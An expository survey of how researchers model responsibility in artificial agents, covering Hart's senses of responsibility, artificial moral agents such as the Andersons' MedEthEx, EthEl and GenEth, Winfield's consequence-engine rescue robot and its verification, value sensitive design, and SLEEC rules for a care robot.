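# Modelling responsibility in artificial agents: artificial moral agents, value sensitive design, reflective equilibrium and multi-agent logic

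## What it means for an artificial agent to be responsible

An artificial agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers want to know how to make such agents behave responsibly, and who is responsible when an agent causes harm.

Research on how artificial agents should behave has taken three main directions. Some researchers give the machine moral reasoning of its own and call the result an artificial moral agent. Others practise value sensitive design, which turns the values of the people a technology affects into requirements for its design. A third group uses reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which a person adjusts principles and judgements to one another until they agree. A different community has done most of the work on who is responsible for harm. It studies multi-agent systems,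 in which the combined actions of several agents determine what happens. Logicians in this community try to define mathematically which agents are responsible for an outcome, and how much. These groups often mean different things by "responsible".

### A missed dose

Suppose a care robot in a nursing home has to bring a resident a heart tablet at eight every evening. One night the manufacturer sends a software update that wipes the resident's entry from the schedule, and the robot stays at its charging point. A nurse is supposed to read the robot's log at nine to catch such failures. But at nine someone on another floor stops breathing, the nurse runs to help, and nobody reads the log. By morning the resident who missed the tablet is in hospital.

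Most accounts of what "responsible" could mean for an artificial agent go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list of senses for machines and keeps four: causal, role, legal and moral.

Causal responsibility is the most general kind. Any actor that is a cause of the outcome has it, even if there are other or more important causes. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something is a cause by checking whether it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. The robot staying put and the log going unread were together enough for the resident to miss the tablet, but neither was enough alone, so both are causes. The faulty update is also a cause, because it kept the robot where it was. Causal responsibility does not require a mind, so even a storm can have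 it.

Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. It is forward-looking, concerning what someone ought to see to regardless of what then happens. The robot had the task of bringing the tablet. The nurse also had a task, along with a moral and a legal duty of care, and the manufacturer had legal duties about the safety of its product. Porter and colleagues hold that the robot can have only tasks. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and in their view the robot is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. They also ask whether a role is fair to give somebody, which depends on whether the role is clear and suits the context, whether the person can carry it out with the support available, and whether it conflicts with the person's other duties. The nurse's role fails this test because it conflicted with the nurse's other duties.

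Blame concerns what has already happened, and it requires more than causation. Porter and colleagues distinguish being the author of an outcome from deserving blame for it. An author caused the outcome, could in practice have chosen not to, and could have foreseen what would follow. To deserve blame, the author must also have failed in a duty or in the care that others can expect. The nurse may just about count as an author of the missed dose, but hardly deserves blame for putting the resident who could not breathe first. An engineer who released the update without checking that it preserved stored schedules is a much better candidate for blame.

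Legal liability has its own rules. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care and a breach of it that caused the kind of harm the duty was meant to prevent. Product liability can apply to a manufacturer without proof of negligence. Had the nurse been negligent, the nursing home might have had to pay as the employer, under vicarious liability. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, points out that vicarious responsibility can fall on someone who did not causally contribute to the harm. A purely causal analysis may therefore miss the party that has to pay.

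Finally, being responsible can mean owing an explanation. The nurse will have to tell the manager what happened at nine o'clock, even if the manager then finds no fault. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) uses the public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick's term "answerability" for the expectation that one will give an account on demand. Answerability is one ingredient of accountability, a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who may judge and sanction it.

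These distinctions matter most to the person working most closely with the machine. Porter and colleagues discuss two terms for that person's position. One is "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision, and the other is "liability sink", the legal equivalent. Their real-world example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

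Ordinary judgements of responsibility only loosely follow philosophers' distinctions, and many people seem willing to blame a machine that they think had little duty. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports an experiment on bail decisions in which participants ascribed tasks and obligations more to human advisers and decision-makers than to AI programs, but ascribed causal responsibility, blame and liability about equally to both.

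### Moral reasoning inside the machine

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor proposed a four-level scale of how much morality a machine can have, which is still used and which he presented again in 2009 in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. Ethical impact agents have effects that matter morally, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design. Examples are a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out and a cockpit alarm that warns pilots they are too close to the ground. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a range of situations, and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents do this too, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor thought researchers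 should aim for explicit ethical agents, because they are sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist.

*Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, distinguishes operational, functional and full morality. Yale Scientific describes Wallach's scale as having two dimensions: autonomy, meaning what the technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, meaning which inputs it can use in a decision. A hammer has neither. A thermostat has a little autonomy, since it can switch on a furnace, and is sensitive to temperature but not to anything of moral interest. With operational morality, all the values lie in the engineers' choices. With functional morality, the machine itself processes moral considerations when it selects an action. An article in Philosophy Now says this becomes necessary when designers can no longer predict how a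 system will behave with new inputs. Virginia Dignum's *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) gives a search engine as an example of the operational level, and assistants that adjust their actions by hard-wired ethical rules as an example of the functional level. Dignum reserves the term "artificial moral agent" for machines that can reflect on their moral behaviour and argue about it. Most authors use the term more loosely, for any machine that uses moral considerations in choosing what to do, without implying that anyone could blame the machine.

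Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could hold a robot responsible. Moor argues that people could hold it causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it. Critics surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reply that a thing that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Deborah Johnson worries instead that calling machines moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them. Wallach and Allen partly concede this, accepting that an exclusive focus on equipping robots to make moral decisions could add to the confusion about who is responsible.

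The older scales also depend on an engineer being able to read the machine's rules. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that this makes them a poor fit for large language models, and proposes judging such systems by how they behave. Brophy leaves culpability aside, reasoning that it probably lies with designers, companies and regulators collectively. It is reasonable to treat the two questions separately, but a system could then meet all ten of Brophy's criteria without anyone knowing who should answer for its mistakes.

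### Values as requirements

Value sensitive design addresses moral questions before a machine is built. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value broadly as what a person or group considers important in life. The method combines three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as the work proceeds. Conceptual investigations identify the direct stakeholders, who use the system, and the indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. They also identify the values at stake and clarify what those values mean. Empirical investigations use interviews, surveys, experiments and observation to find out how people understand and rank the values in practice. Technical investigations examine how existing technology helps or hinders a value, or involve designing something that supports it better.

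Their example of web cookies, the small files that let sites recognise a returning browser, shows how the parts affect one another. Friedman and several colleagues first divided informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted all cookies by default and gave users no information about the benefits or harms of a particular cookie. So the team modified the Mozilla browser to list each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red, the rest in green, and details one click away. In trials of this design, they found that people who face too many requests for consent grow numb to them and click through by rote, which defeats the purpose. The original analysis had missed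 this, so the team added minimal distraction as a sixth criterion of informed consent.

Dignum recommends using the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's value hierarchy to turn values into something an engineer can build. Each design requirement exists for the sake of a norm, and each norm for the sake of a value, so the hierarchy records why each requirement is there. In the nursing home, the value might be the residents' safety, the norm might be that no missed dose goes unnoticed, and the requirement might be an alarm that sounds in the staff room if the tablet is still in its tray at half past eight.

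Value sensitive design does not settle how to weigh one value against another. Friedman and colleagues ask whether moral values such as privacy should trump non-moral ones such as taste, and leave the answer to each project's conceptual investigation. Surveys cannot settle the question either because, as Dignum observes, a society can accept what is morally unacceptable or reject what is morally acceptable. Even a complete value hierarchy that included the alarm would not identify who is at fault when the alarm sounds at night and nobody comes.

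### Adjusting principles and judgements

Reflective equilibrium, the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, is a method for people rather than machines. Carl Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. Nelson Goodman described the underlying idea for logic, where we justify rules of inference by the inferences we accept, and particular inferences by the rules. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it, and Norman Daniels developed it further.

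Reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgements, which for Rawls are those a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Suppose someone considers the missed dose and confidently judges that neither the nurse nor anyone else in the nursing home is to blame. A natural principle would be that anyone who fails to carry out a duty is to blame. That would make the nurse blameworthy, so the person amends the principle to say that failing in a duty is blameworthy unless a weightier duty stood in the way. The amended principle clears the nurse, but it blames the manager, who put one nurse on two floors at night to save money and had no weightier duty that would excuse this. The person must now either amend the principle again or give up the judgement that nobody else in the home is to blame. If the principle looks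 right in other cases, the judgement should go. The person has reached equilibrium when nothing further needs changing.

A narrow reflective equilibrium is reached once principles fit the initial judgements with only small corrections. A wide one also requires weighing rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from outside ethics, which here might include the psychology of attention under stress or an account of what free choice requires. Daniels adds that background theories must have some independent support, because a theory that rests on the same judgements as a principle gives that principle no further support.

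The standard objection to reflective equilibrium is that beliefs can be coherent without being credible. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think that people's stronger initial moral beliefs are more credible, so the method might produce only a consistent fiction. Defenders answer that the beliefs in a wide equilibrium, unlike most beliefs, have been exposed to every available argument. They more readily concede that two careful people may reach different equilibria, as may one person who takes the considerations in a different order. Peter Singer found the wide form of the method close to vacuous, since it can absorb any criticism as one more consideration. This openness may be a merit for a philosopher, but a programmer who wants to run the method on a computer has to decide what counts as fit, what may change and when to stop, and the philosophical literature leaves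 much of that open. Even after those decisions, the output is a position on who is to blame, and other people may have good reasons not to share it.

### Many hands

The nursing home, with its robot, nurse and distant engineers, is a small multi-agent system if people count as agents as well as programs. In such systems it is hard to say who is responsible for what, because many agents contributed and no single contribution would have been enough to cause the outcome. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

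The classic case in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents and found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of the first reports. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, that she ignored them and failed to notice that the machine was set to overdose a patient. Leveson and Turner concluded that it is hard to blame any one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that moral responsibility does not vanish in such a case, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

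Some of this difficulty comes from a lack of evidence, but complete information would not remove it. Suppose three robots each bring a resident one extra tablet because of a scheduling error, and two extra tablets are enough to do harm. Under the obvious counterfactual test, an agent is responsible if the outcome would have been different had it acted otherwise. No robot meets this condition, because the other two would have done the harm without it. By this test, nobody is responsible, a result that Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call a responsibility gap. Under the test that Porter and colleagues prefer, all three robots are causes, because any two of them form a sufficient set in which each is necessary. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about who was responsible if they use different definitions.

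A model with only one agent leaves out the question of how agents share responsibility. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, treats the decisions of everyone else as part of the environment. This is sound for planning, because a robot can plan around a nurse's movements whether they come from deliberation or from chance, provided that the model has the probabilities right. But the model then does not represent the nurse as an agent who can share responsibility with the robot.

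Human organisations reduce the problem with a chain of command, which settles in advance who bears ultimate responsibility. Teams of AI agents may have no such chain. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which a coordinating program has nominal authority but little information about how the agents under it reason, while those agents control what happens but lack the wider context.

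### Responsible but not accountable

Dignum's paper is an early attempt to combine two of the three approaches, value sensitive design and artificial moral agents, in one engineering process. In the analysis phase, engineers identify the values that society holds, decide who or what will make the morally difficult decisions, and link the values to formal requirements. An artificial moral agent is only one of four options for making those decisions.

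Dignum's example of a medicine dispenser that has too little of a drug for two patients shows how four approaches to a moral dilemma differ. Under human control, the dispenser calls a nurse, who needs enough information at that moment to decide well. Under regulation, the environment prevents the dilemma from arising. The pharmacy might guarantee that stocks never run so low, much as the road infrastructure on a smart highway controls the vehicles. An artificial moral agent would evaluate the consequences for both patients, choose, and explain its choice in moral terms. Finally, the dispenser could choose at random, on the reasoning that when both choices are wrong, it may be better not to choose deliberately.

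Dignum then asks who is responsible and who is accountable under each option, defining accountability to include answerability, blameworthiness and liability, and responsibility as being in charge or being the cause of success or failure. By these definitions, a learning algorithm that cannot explain its decision is "not accountable but responsible", because people can identify it as the direct cause, though it cannot answer for what it did. Dignum contrasts it with company heads who have claimed to be answerable for business decisions but not responsible for fraud. With random choice, Dignum says that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible, which is odd, since a dispenser that draws lots causes the outcome as surely as one that calculates.

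The claim is more modest than it sounds, because in Hart's senses the machine has only causal responsibility and perhaps a task, and Porter and colleagues would grant it both. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had earlier argued the reverse, that artificial agents can be accountable but not responsible. They compared such agents to dogs, which can be the source of a morally significant act and which people correct without thinking them morally responsible. The two positions are much closer than their wording suggests, since Floridi and Sanders used "accountable" to mean open to correction, while Dignum uses it to mean able to answer.

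In Dignum's table of the options, human control delegates everything to the user, which is how crumple zones come about, while regulation makes institutions both accountable and responsible. The artificial moral agent poses a harder problem, because the table assigns accountability to the system "by explanation". An explanation might supply answerability, but Dignum's definition also included blameworthiness and liability, and a dispenser that explains its actions still has no money to pay compensation. Cranefield and Oren report that Dignum's later view of responsibility centres on developers and organisations *taking* it for their systems.

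When judging any model of a responsible agent, it helps to ask where its values come from, what it computes, and whether the result identifies who is accountable for the outcome. The values might come from a programmer, the people affected, one person's considered judgements, or a mass of text. The model might compute an action, a verdict on someone else's action, or an agent's share in an outcome.

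## Early artificial moral agents: a medication reminder and a rescue robot

When Moor published his four-level scale in 2006, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson were already trying to build an explicit ethical agent. They chose medical ethics because they thought its experts agreed with one another more than other ethicists did. With Chris Armen, they wrote MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on one kind of dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment the worker has recommended, the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

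The Andersons built on the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty. People should generally fulfil such a duty, but another duty can override it. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they give the example of breaking a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. MedEthEx uses three duties from the biomedical ethics of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: to avoid harming the patient, to do the patient good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Beauchamp and Childress provide no procedure for resolving conflicts between these duties, and the Andersons hoped a machine could learn one from examples.

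### Scoring a refusal

MedEthEx gives each action a whole number for each duty, from −2 for a severe violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Suppose that a nursing-home resident refuses a heart tablet and will come to some harm without it. A plausible scoring would be:

| Action | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −1 | −1 | +1 |
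| Difference | +2 | +2 | −2 |

The program works with the differences in the bottom row. Anderson and Anderson report in *GenEth* (2014) that they had earlier proved that adding up these differences, with a fixed weight for each duty, cannot capture how the duties interact. So they used inductive logic programming, a machine-learning technique that searches for a logical rule that fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

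This dilemma allows only 18 distinct cases. The Andersons gave the program four of them, with answers drawn from a discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. They assumed that bioethicists would agree with those answers. The program found the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. This principle also gave the right answer in the other 14 cases.

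By this principle, the worker should try again if the resident refused because of pain or a misunderstanding. If the tablet were a vitamin, accepting the refusal might score 0 on avoiding harm and −1 on doing good, and the worker should leave the resident alone.

### From adviser to robot

MedEthEx only gave advice. The Andersons next applied its principle to a machine that acts by itself, which they named EthEl, for "ethical elder care". They programmed a first version into Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. The robot can find a patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and email an overseer, usually a doctor.

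The doctor enters when the patient should take the medicine, the most harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the most good the medicine could do and how long that benefit would take to disappear. From these figures the robot calculates how the score for each duty changes over time. If the greatest possible harm is 2 and it develops steadily over ten hours, the harm score is 1 five hours after a missed dose, and leaving the patient alone looks worse than it did at the start. The robot reminds the patient once its principle ranks reminding above not reminding. It emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

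In the version of the principle printed in Scientific American, the robot should challenge a patient whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This version omits the earlier condition that the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous. If both versions are applied literally, MedEthEx would advise a health worker to respect the decision of a competent adult who understands the risks and still refuses, while the robot would email the doctor.

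### Learning from agreed cases

GenEth, which the Andersons presented in 2014, extends the method to any dilemma with two possible actions. An ethicist enters a case, judges which action is better, and names and scores the features that matter. The program derives the duties from these entries rather than starting with a list of them.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take over from its driver. In their first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object in the road, so the ethicist judges that the car should not take over. Taking over and leaving the driver in control score the same on avoiding a collision and on staying in lane. On respect for the driver's autonomy, leaving the driver in control scores +1 and taking over scores −1, so the better action is ahead by 2. Swapping the two actions gives a negative example, in which the action treated as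 preferred is behind by 2.

The program begins with the most permissive principle, under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum differences it requires until the principle rejects the negative example. Here it only has to require that the preferred action be at most 1 point worse on autonomy.

In the second case the driver keeps drifting out of lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist judges that the car should take over. Taking over gains 2 points on staying in lane and loses 2 on autonomy, so the existing principle gives the wrong answer. The program replaces it with a principle that has two alternative clauses. One action is now preferable to another if either:

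- it is at least 1 point better on staying in lane, or
- it is at most 1 point worse on staying in lane and at most 1 point worse on autonomy.

This gives the right answer in both cases and rejects both reversals. After six cases, the principle has five clauses. An engineer can trace each clause to the cases it came from and so explain why the machine chose one action over another.

The Andersons took the idea of refining principles in this way from Rawls's reflective equilibrium, as they explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* in Philosophy Now. GenEth implements part of this method. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes them or score an existing feature more finely. The ethicist can also edit or delete a case by hand. But the learning algorithm treats every verdict as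 fixed, whereas reflective equilibrium allows judgements to be revised to fit principles. The formal models of reflective equilibrium that philosophers later built also allow this.

A principle learned from six cases also has gaps. One clause of the driving principle ranks an action higher if it is at least 1 point better on staying in lane, regardless of its other effects. Another ranks an action higher if it is at least 1 point better on preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car would stay in lane if it took over. The car should take over under the lane clause but not under the harm clause, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle. The program would have to revise it if someone thought of this case and added it.

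### Five ethicists and 28 questions

To evaluate the principles, Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a machine's choices with those of ethicists facing the same dilemmas. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) agreed with the program's, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with it on every question.

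One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist's answers, the agreement rate is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The ethicist who agreed least often did so on 21 of the 28 questions. 60% of the questions came from cases the Andersons had used to train the program. Those questions show whether other ethicists share the project's verdicts, but only the remaining 40% test whether the principles carry over to new cases.

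The ethicists disagreed with the program most about refused treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, and they think people are less likely to use an autonomous system for this dilemma. Yet they took the reminder robot's first principle from it because the same three duties were involved.

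Their later robots chose among more actions. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) scored six actions on seven duties. In one situation, reminding a patient scores +1 on honouring commitments and −1 on maintaining the robot's readiness. Recharging has the opposite scores, and the principle ranks reminding first. Warning the patient lowers the score for respect for autonomy by 1, and notifying an overseer lowers it by 2. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran the method on a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

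None of these systems works out who is responsible for a wrong reminder. Suppose the doctor enters twelve hours instead of two for the time it takes harm to develop, and the resident is in hospital before the robot sends its email. The robot applied its principle correctly to the figures it had. Its decision depended on the doctor's entry, the ethicists' verdicts and the programmer's formula for how harm grows, none of which it questions. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons write that they want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on its human designers and builders, but in this example the doctor made the mistake.

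### A robot that simulates before it moves

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given a robot moral principles, however limited. One was the Andersons', and the other was a rescue robot that Winfield, Blum and Liu described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). The rescue robot uses a "consequence engine" instead of verdicts from ethicists. This simulator predicts how each possible action would affect the robot and anyone nearby.

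Suppose a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and the robot has four possible actions. The engine scores how dangerous each predicted outcome is: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

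If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it should move ahead to the right and risk bumping into the person, even though standing still would keep the robot perfectly safe.

Winfield and colleagues tried this with e-pucks, small mobile robots, in a 220 by 180 centimetre arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot, called A after Isaac Asimov, had the consequence engine. Another, H, stood in for the human. H could not detect the hole but turned away from obstacles it sensed, so A could save it by getting in its way.

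The engine ran on a laptop and started again every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each half second allowed 300 seconds of simulation, enough to follow about 30 actions for ten seconds each. Instead of using the simple rule above, the engine scored a grid of points A could move to. Points nearer A's goal scored better. When H was in danger, points nearer H also scored better, and this carried more weight than closeness to the goal.

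Winfield's Robohub article *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* describes the consequence engine as a governor that rules actions out but does not tell the robot what to do. This understates its role in the rescue trials, where the stronger term steered A towards whoever was in danger.

### Two people in danger

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. In every run where H was heading for the hole, A left its route, deflected H and then carried on to its goal. Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H, and ran the experiment 33 times. A saved at least one stand-in in 19 runs, including three in which it saved both. In the other 14 runs it saved neither.

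In one failure that Winfield and colleagues describe in detail, the engine detected danger to both but gave neither priority, and A tried to reach both at once and arrived too late for either. The engine keeps no memory from one half second to the next, so nothing commits A to a choice once it has started moving. Most of the successes came from noise, in the form of small differences in where and when the robots started. Because of these differences, the engine sometimes detected danger to one slightly earlier, and A went to that one first.

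A rule such as "save H first" would have removed the hesitation. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. Their decision was principled, but having no rule is also a choice, and because of it the robot saved neither "human" in 14 runs.

### What the proofs cover

Experiments show only what a robot did while it was being observed. To get a stronger guarantee, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used model checking in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). In model checking, software works through every possible run of a program and tests whether a logical statement holds in all of them. This requires a finite number of situations, so they rewrote the engine and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid, with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each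 of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The new engine ranks actions by their outcomes for humans first and for robots second. It adds up the severity of each action's predicted outcomes for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. From those, it keeps the actions with the lowest total for robots. No benefit to the robot can therefore make up for a worse outcome for a human. In the 2014 version, which added weighted scores together, such a benefit could make up for a worse human outcome, depending on the weights.

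Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that no human falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human. They did prove, for each human, that if the robot registers that the human is in danger and that there is a safe path to that human, the human does not fall.

Despite this guarantee, a further calculation showed that the second human falls with a probability of about 72%, although the first never falls. The robot starts by moving to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole blocks its way to the second human. The proof does not count this as a failure, because by the time the human is in danger there is no safe path. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless move now may leave only bad options later.

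They also tested the engine without the grid, on four abstract actions. Any action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. The model checker covered all 65,536 possible situations. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action. They proved similar statements for the other outcomes, and together these results confirmed that the engine follows the intended order of priorities.

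The proofs concern decisions based on predictions and do not show that the predictions are correct. They also do not cover the physical e-pucks, which ran different software. Dennis and colleagues point out that the priorities come from outside the system. The engine also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, which Dennis and colleagues thought too simple for robots in the home, where privacy can conflict with a duty to report.

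*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), a paper on ethical decision-making models, discusses these proofs alongside the Andersons' test. The two checks complement each other, since a machine could pass either one and fail the other. Dennis and colleagues checked whether a machine keeps to the priorities its designers chose, while the Andersons checked whether ethicists agree with a machine's choices.

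### Other agents as moving objects

The consequence engine represents everyone else as a moving object whose path it has to predict. A assumes that H will continue in a straight line at its present speed, and corrects the prediction every half second. These predictions are good enough for A to intercept H.

The engine would work less well with several rescuers. Suppose there are two robots like A and two people walking towards the hole. Each robot would predict that the other will keep to its course, so neither could rely on the other to save one of the people, and both might go after the same one. If the other person fell, the engine could not determine whether either or both robots had failed in a duty, because it cannot represent a duty that two agents share.

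Winfield's remarks on intention do not fill this gap. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield replies to critics who would rather call such machines safe than moral, arguing that the intention behind an act makes it ethical and that the intentions behind a robot's acts belong to its designers. This gives the designers credit for a rescue, but it is less helpful when robots from two manufacturers get in each other's way.

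### What came next

Researchers continued to build such systems by hand. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later consequence engine that ran on Nao robots and simulated only a sample of the possible actions. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019), Misselhorn called the Andersons' work pioneering and designed a new module for the same setting. The 2025 paper on verification and validation uses Petri nets, a mathematical formalism for describing processes, so that designers can specify and check an ethical decision model within one framework.

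Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, argues that developers should instead build moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which the machines will operate, including the parts unrelated to morality. In a nursing home, that would mean studying how nurses deal with refused tablets before assigning scores to duties.

According to Winfield, explicit ethical agents existed in 2019 only as a handful of laboratory prototypes. Winfield doubted that it was wise to put them to real use, and thought the public should be consulted first if they ever became practical. Much of the research on machine moral judgement has since moved to large language models, which learn moral judgements from vast amounts of text and have no table of duties that an engineer could inspect.

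Robots that help with medication have reached people's homes. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes ElliQ, a talking companion robot that looks like a desk lamp. It keeps track of a user's medications without supervision and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. It cannot access the user's financial data, even if the user asks it to. That restriction makes ElliQ an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms.

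## A care robot whose rules come from the values of the people it affects

The principle in the Andersons' reminder robot came from the verdicts of ethicists. Practitioners of value sensitive design start instead from the values of the people a machine will affect. They then have to turn broad values such as autonomy into instructions that a computer can follow and an engineer can check.

### From a value to a measurement

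One tool for this is van de Poel's hierarchy of values, norms and design requirements. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes a lecture in which van de Poel used the example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm that serves it is enough living space for each hen. The requirements are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

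An area of 450 square centimetres is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper. Someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said the method does not cover it. The hierarchy shows how a requirement serves a value, but not whether anyone should build the product.

A designer also has to decide what the value means before deriving anything from it, because following the hierarchy faithfully can lead to a different design for each meaning. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives the example of users' privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs a database of each user's choices about sharing and a screen for changing them. If it means that information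 flows only where people think it appropriate, the designer has to build those norms into the app, so that medical data may go to a doctor but not to an employer.

### From autonomy to a spoken yes

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, also work from principles to requirements, but end with rules that software can check. They call these SLEEC rules, after the five kinds of norm in the title. Their process has five stages: specifying what the agent can do, eliciting rules from the people concerned, checking the rules for faults, building the agent, and verifying that it complies. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it can return to an earlier one. If it cannot solve the problem there either, the project stops, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome.

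Their example is ALMI, a prototype that uses a TIAGo robot, a wheeled machine with an arm, to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The ALMI project worked with prospective users and carers at an Alzheimer centre in Barcelona to choose two tasks. The robot helps cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help if the person falls or there is a fire.

The list of capabilities separates events, which happen at a moment, from measures, which the robot can read at any time. MealTime, HumanOnFloor, SmokeDetectorAlarm and CallEmergencySupport are events. Measures, such as userOccupied, start with a lowercase letter. userOccupied is true when the person is doing something the robot should not interrupt. Some capabilities are included only because of a norm. For instance, a robot that can tell when someone is unwell also needs a way to call for help.

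Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users then work out the rules together. They draw principles, such as respect for autonomy, from sources such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, professional codes and social custom. A robot cannot detect autonomy, so the group chooses a proxy, something the robot can detect that stands in for the principle. Here the proxy is assent, meaning whether the person agrees to the robot calling for help. The group links assent to a measure called humanAssents, which the robot's voice recognition supplies.

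A SLEEC rule has this form:

```
when [event] and [condition] then [response] within [time]
unless [other condition] then [other response]
```

Only "when", "then" and what follows each of them are compulsory. Calinescu and colleagues call the "unless" clauses defeaters. If several apply at once, the outermost takes precedence, and if it has no response of its own, the whole rule lapses. ALMI's mealtime rule, R1, is an easy case:

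```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

Rule R3, about falls, starts with a duty to help: `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. A defeater adds respect for autonomy: `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. The "not" before `CallEmergencySupport` turns the time limit into a ban, so if the person refuses, the robot may not call for four minutes.

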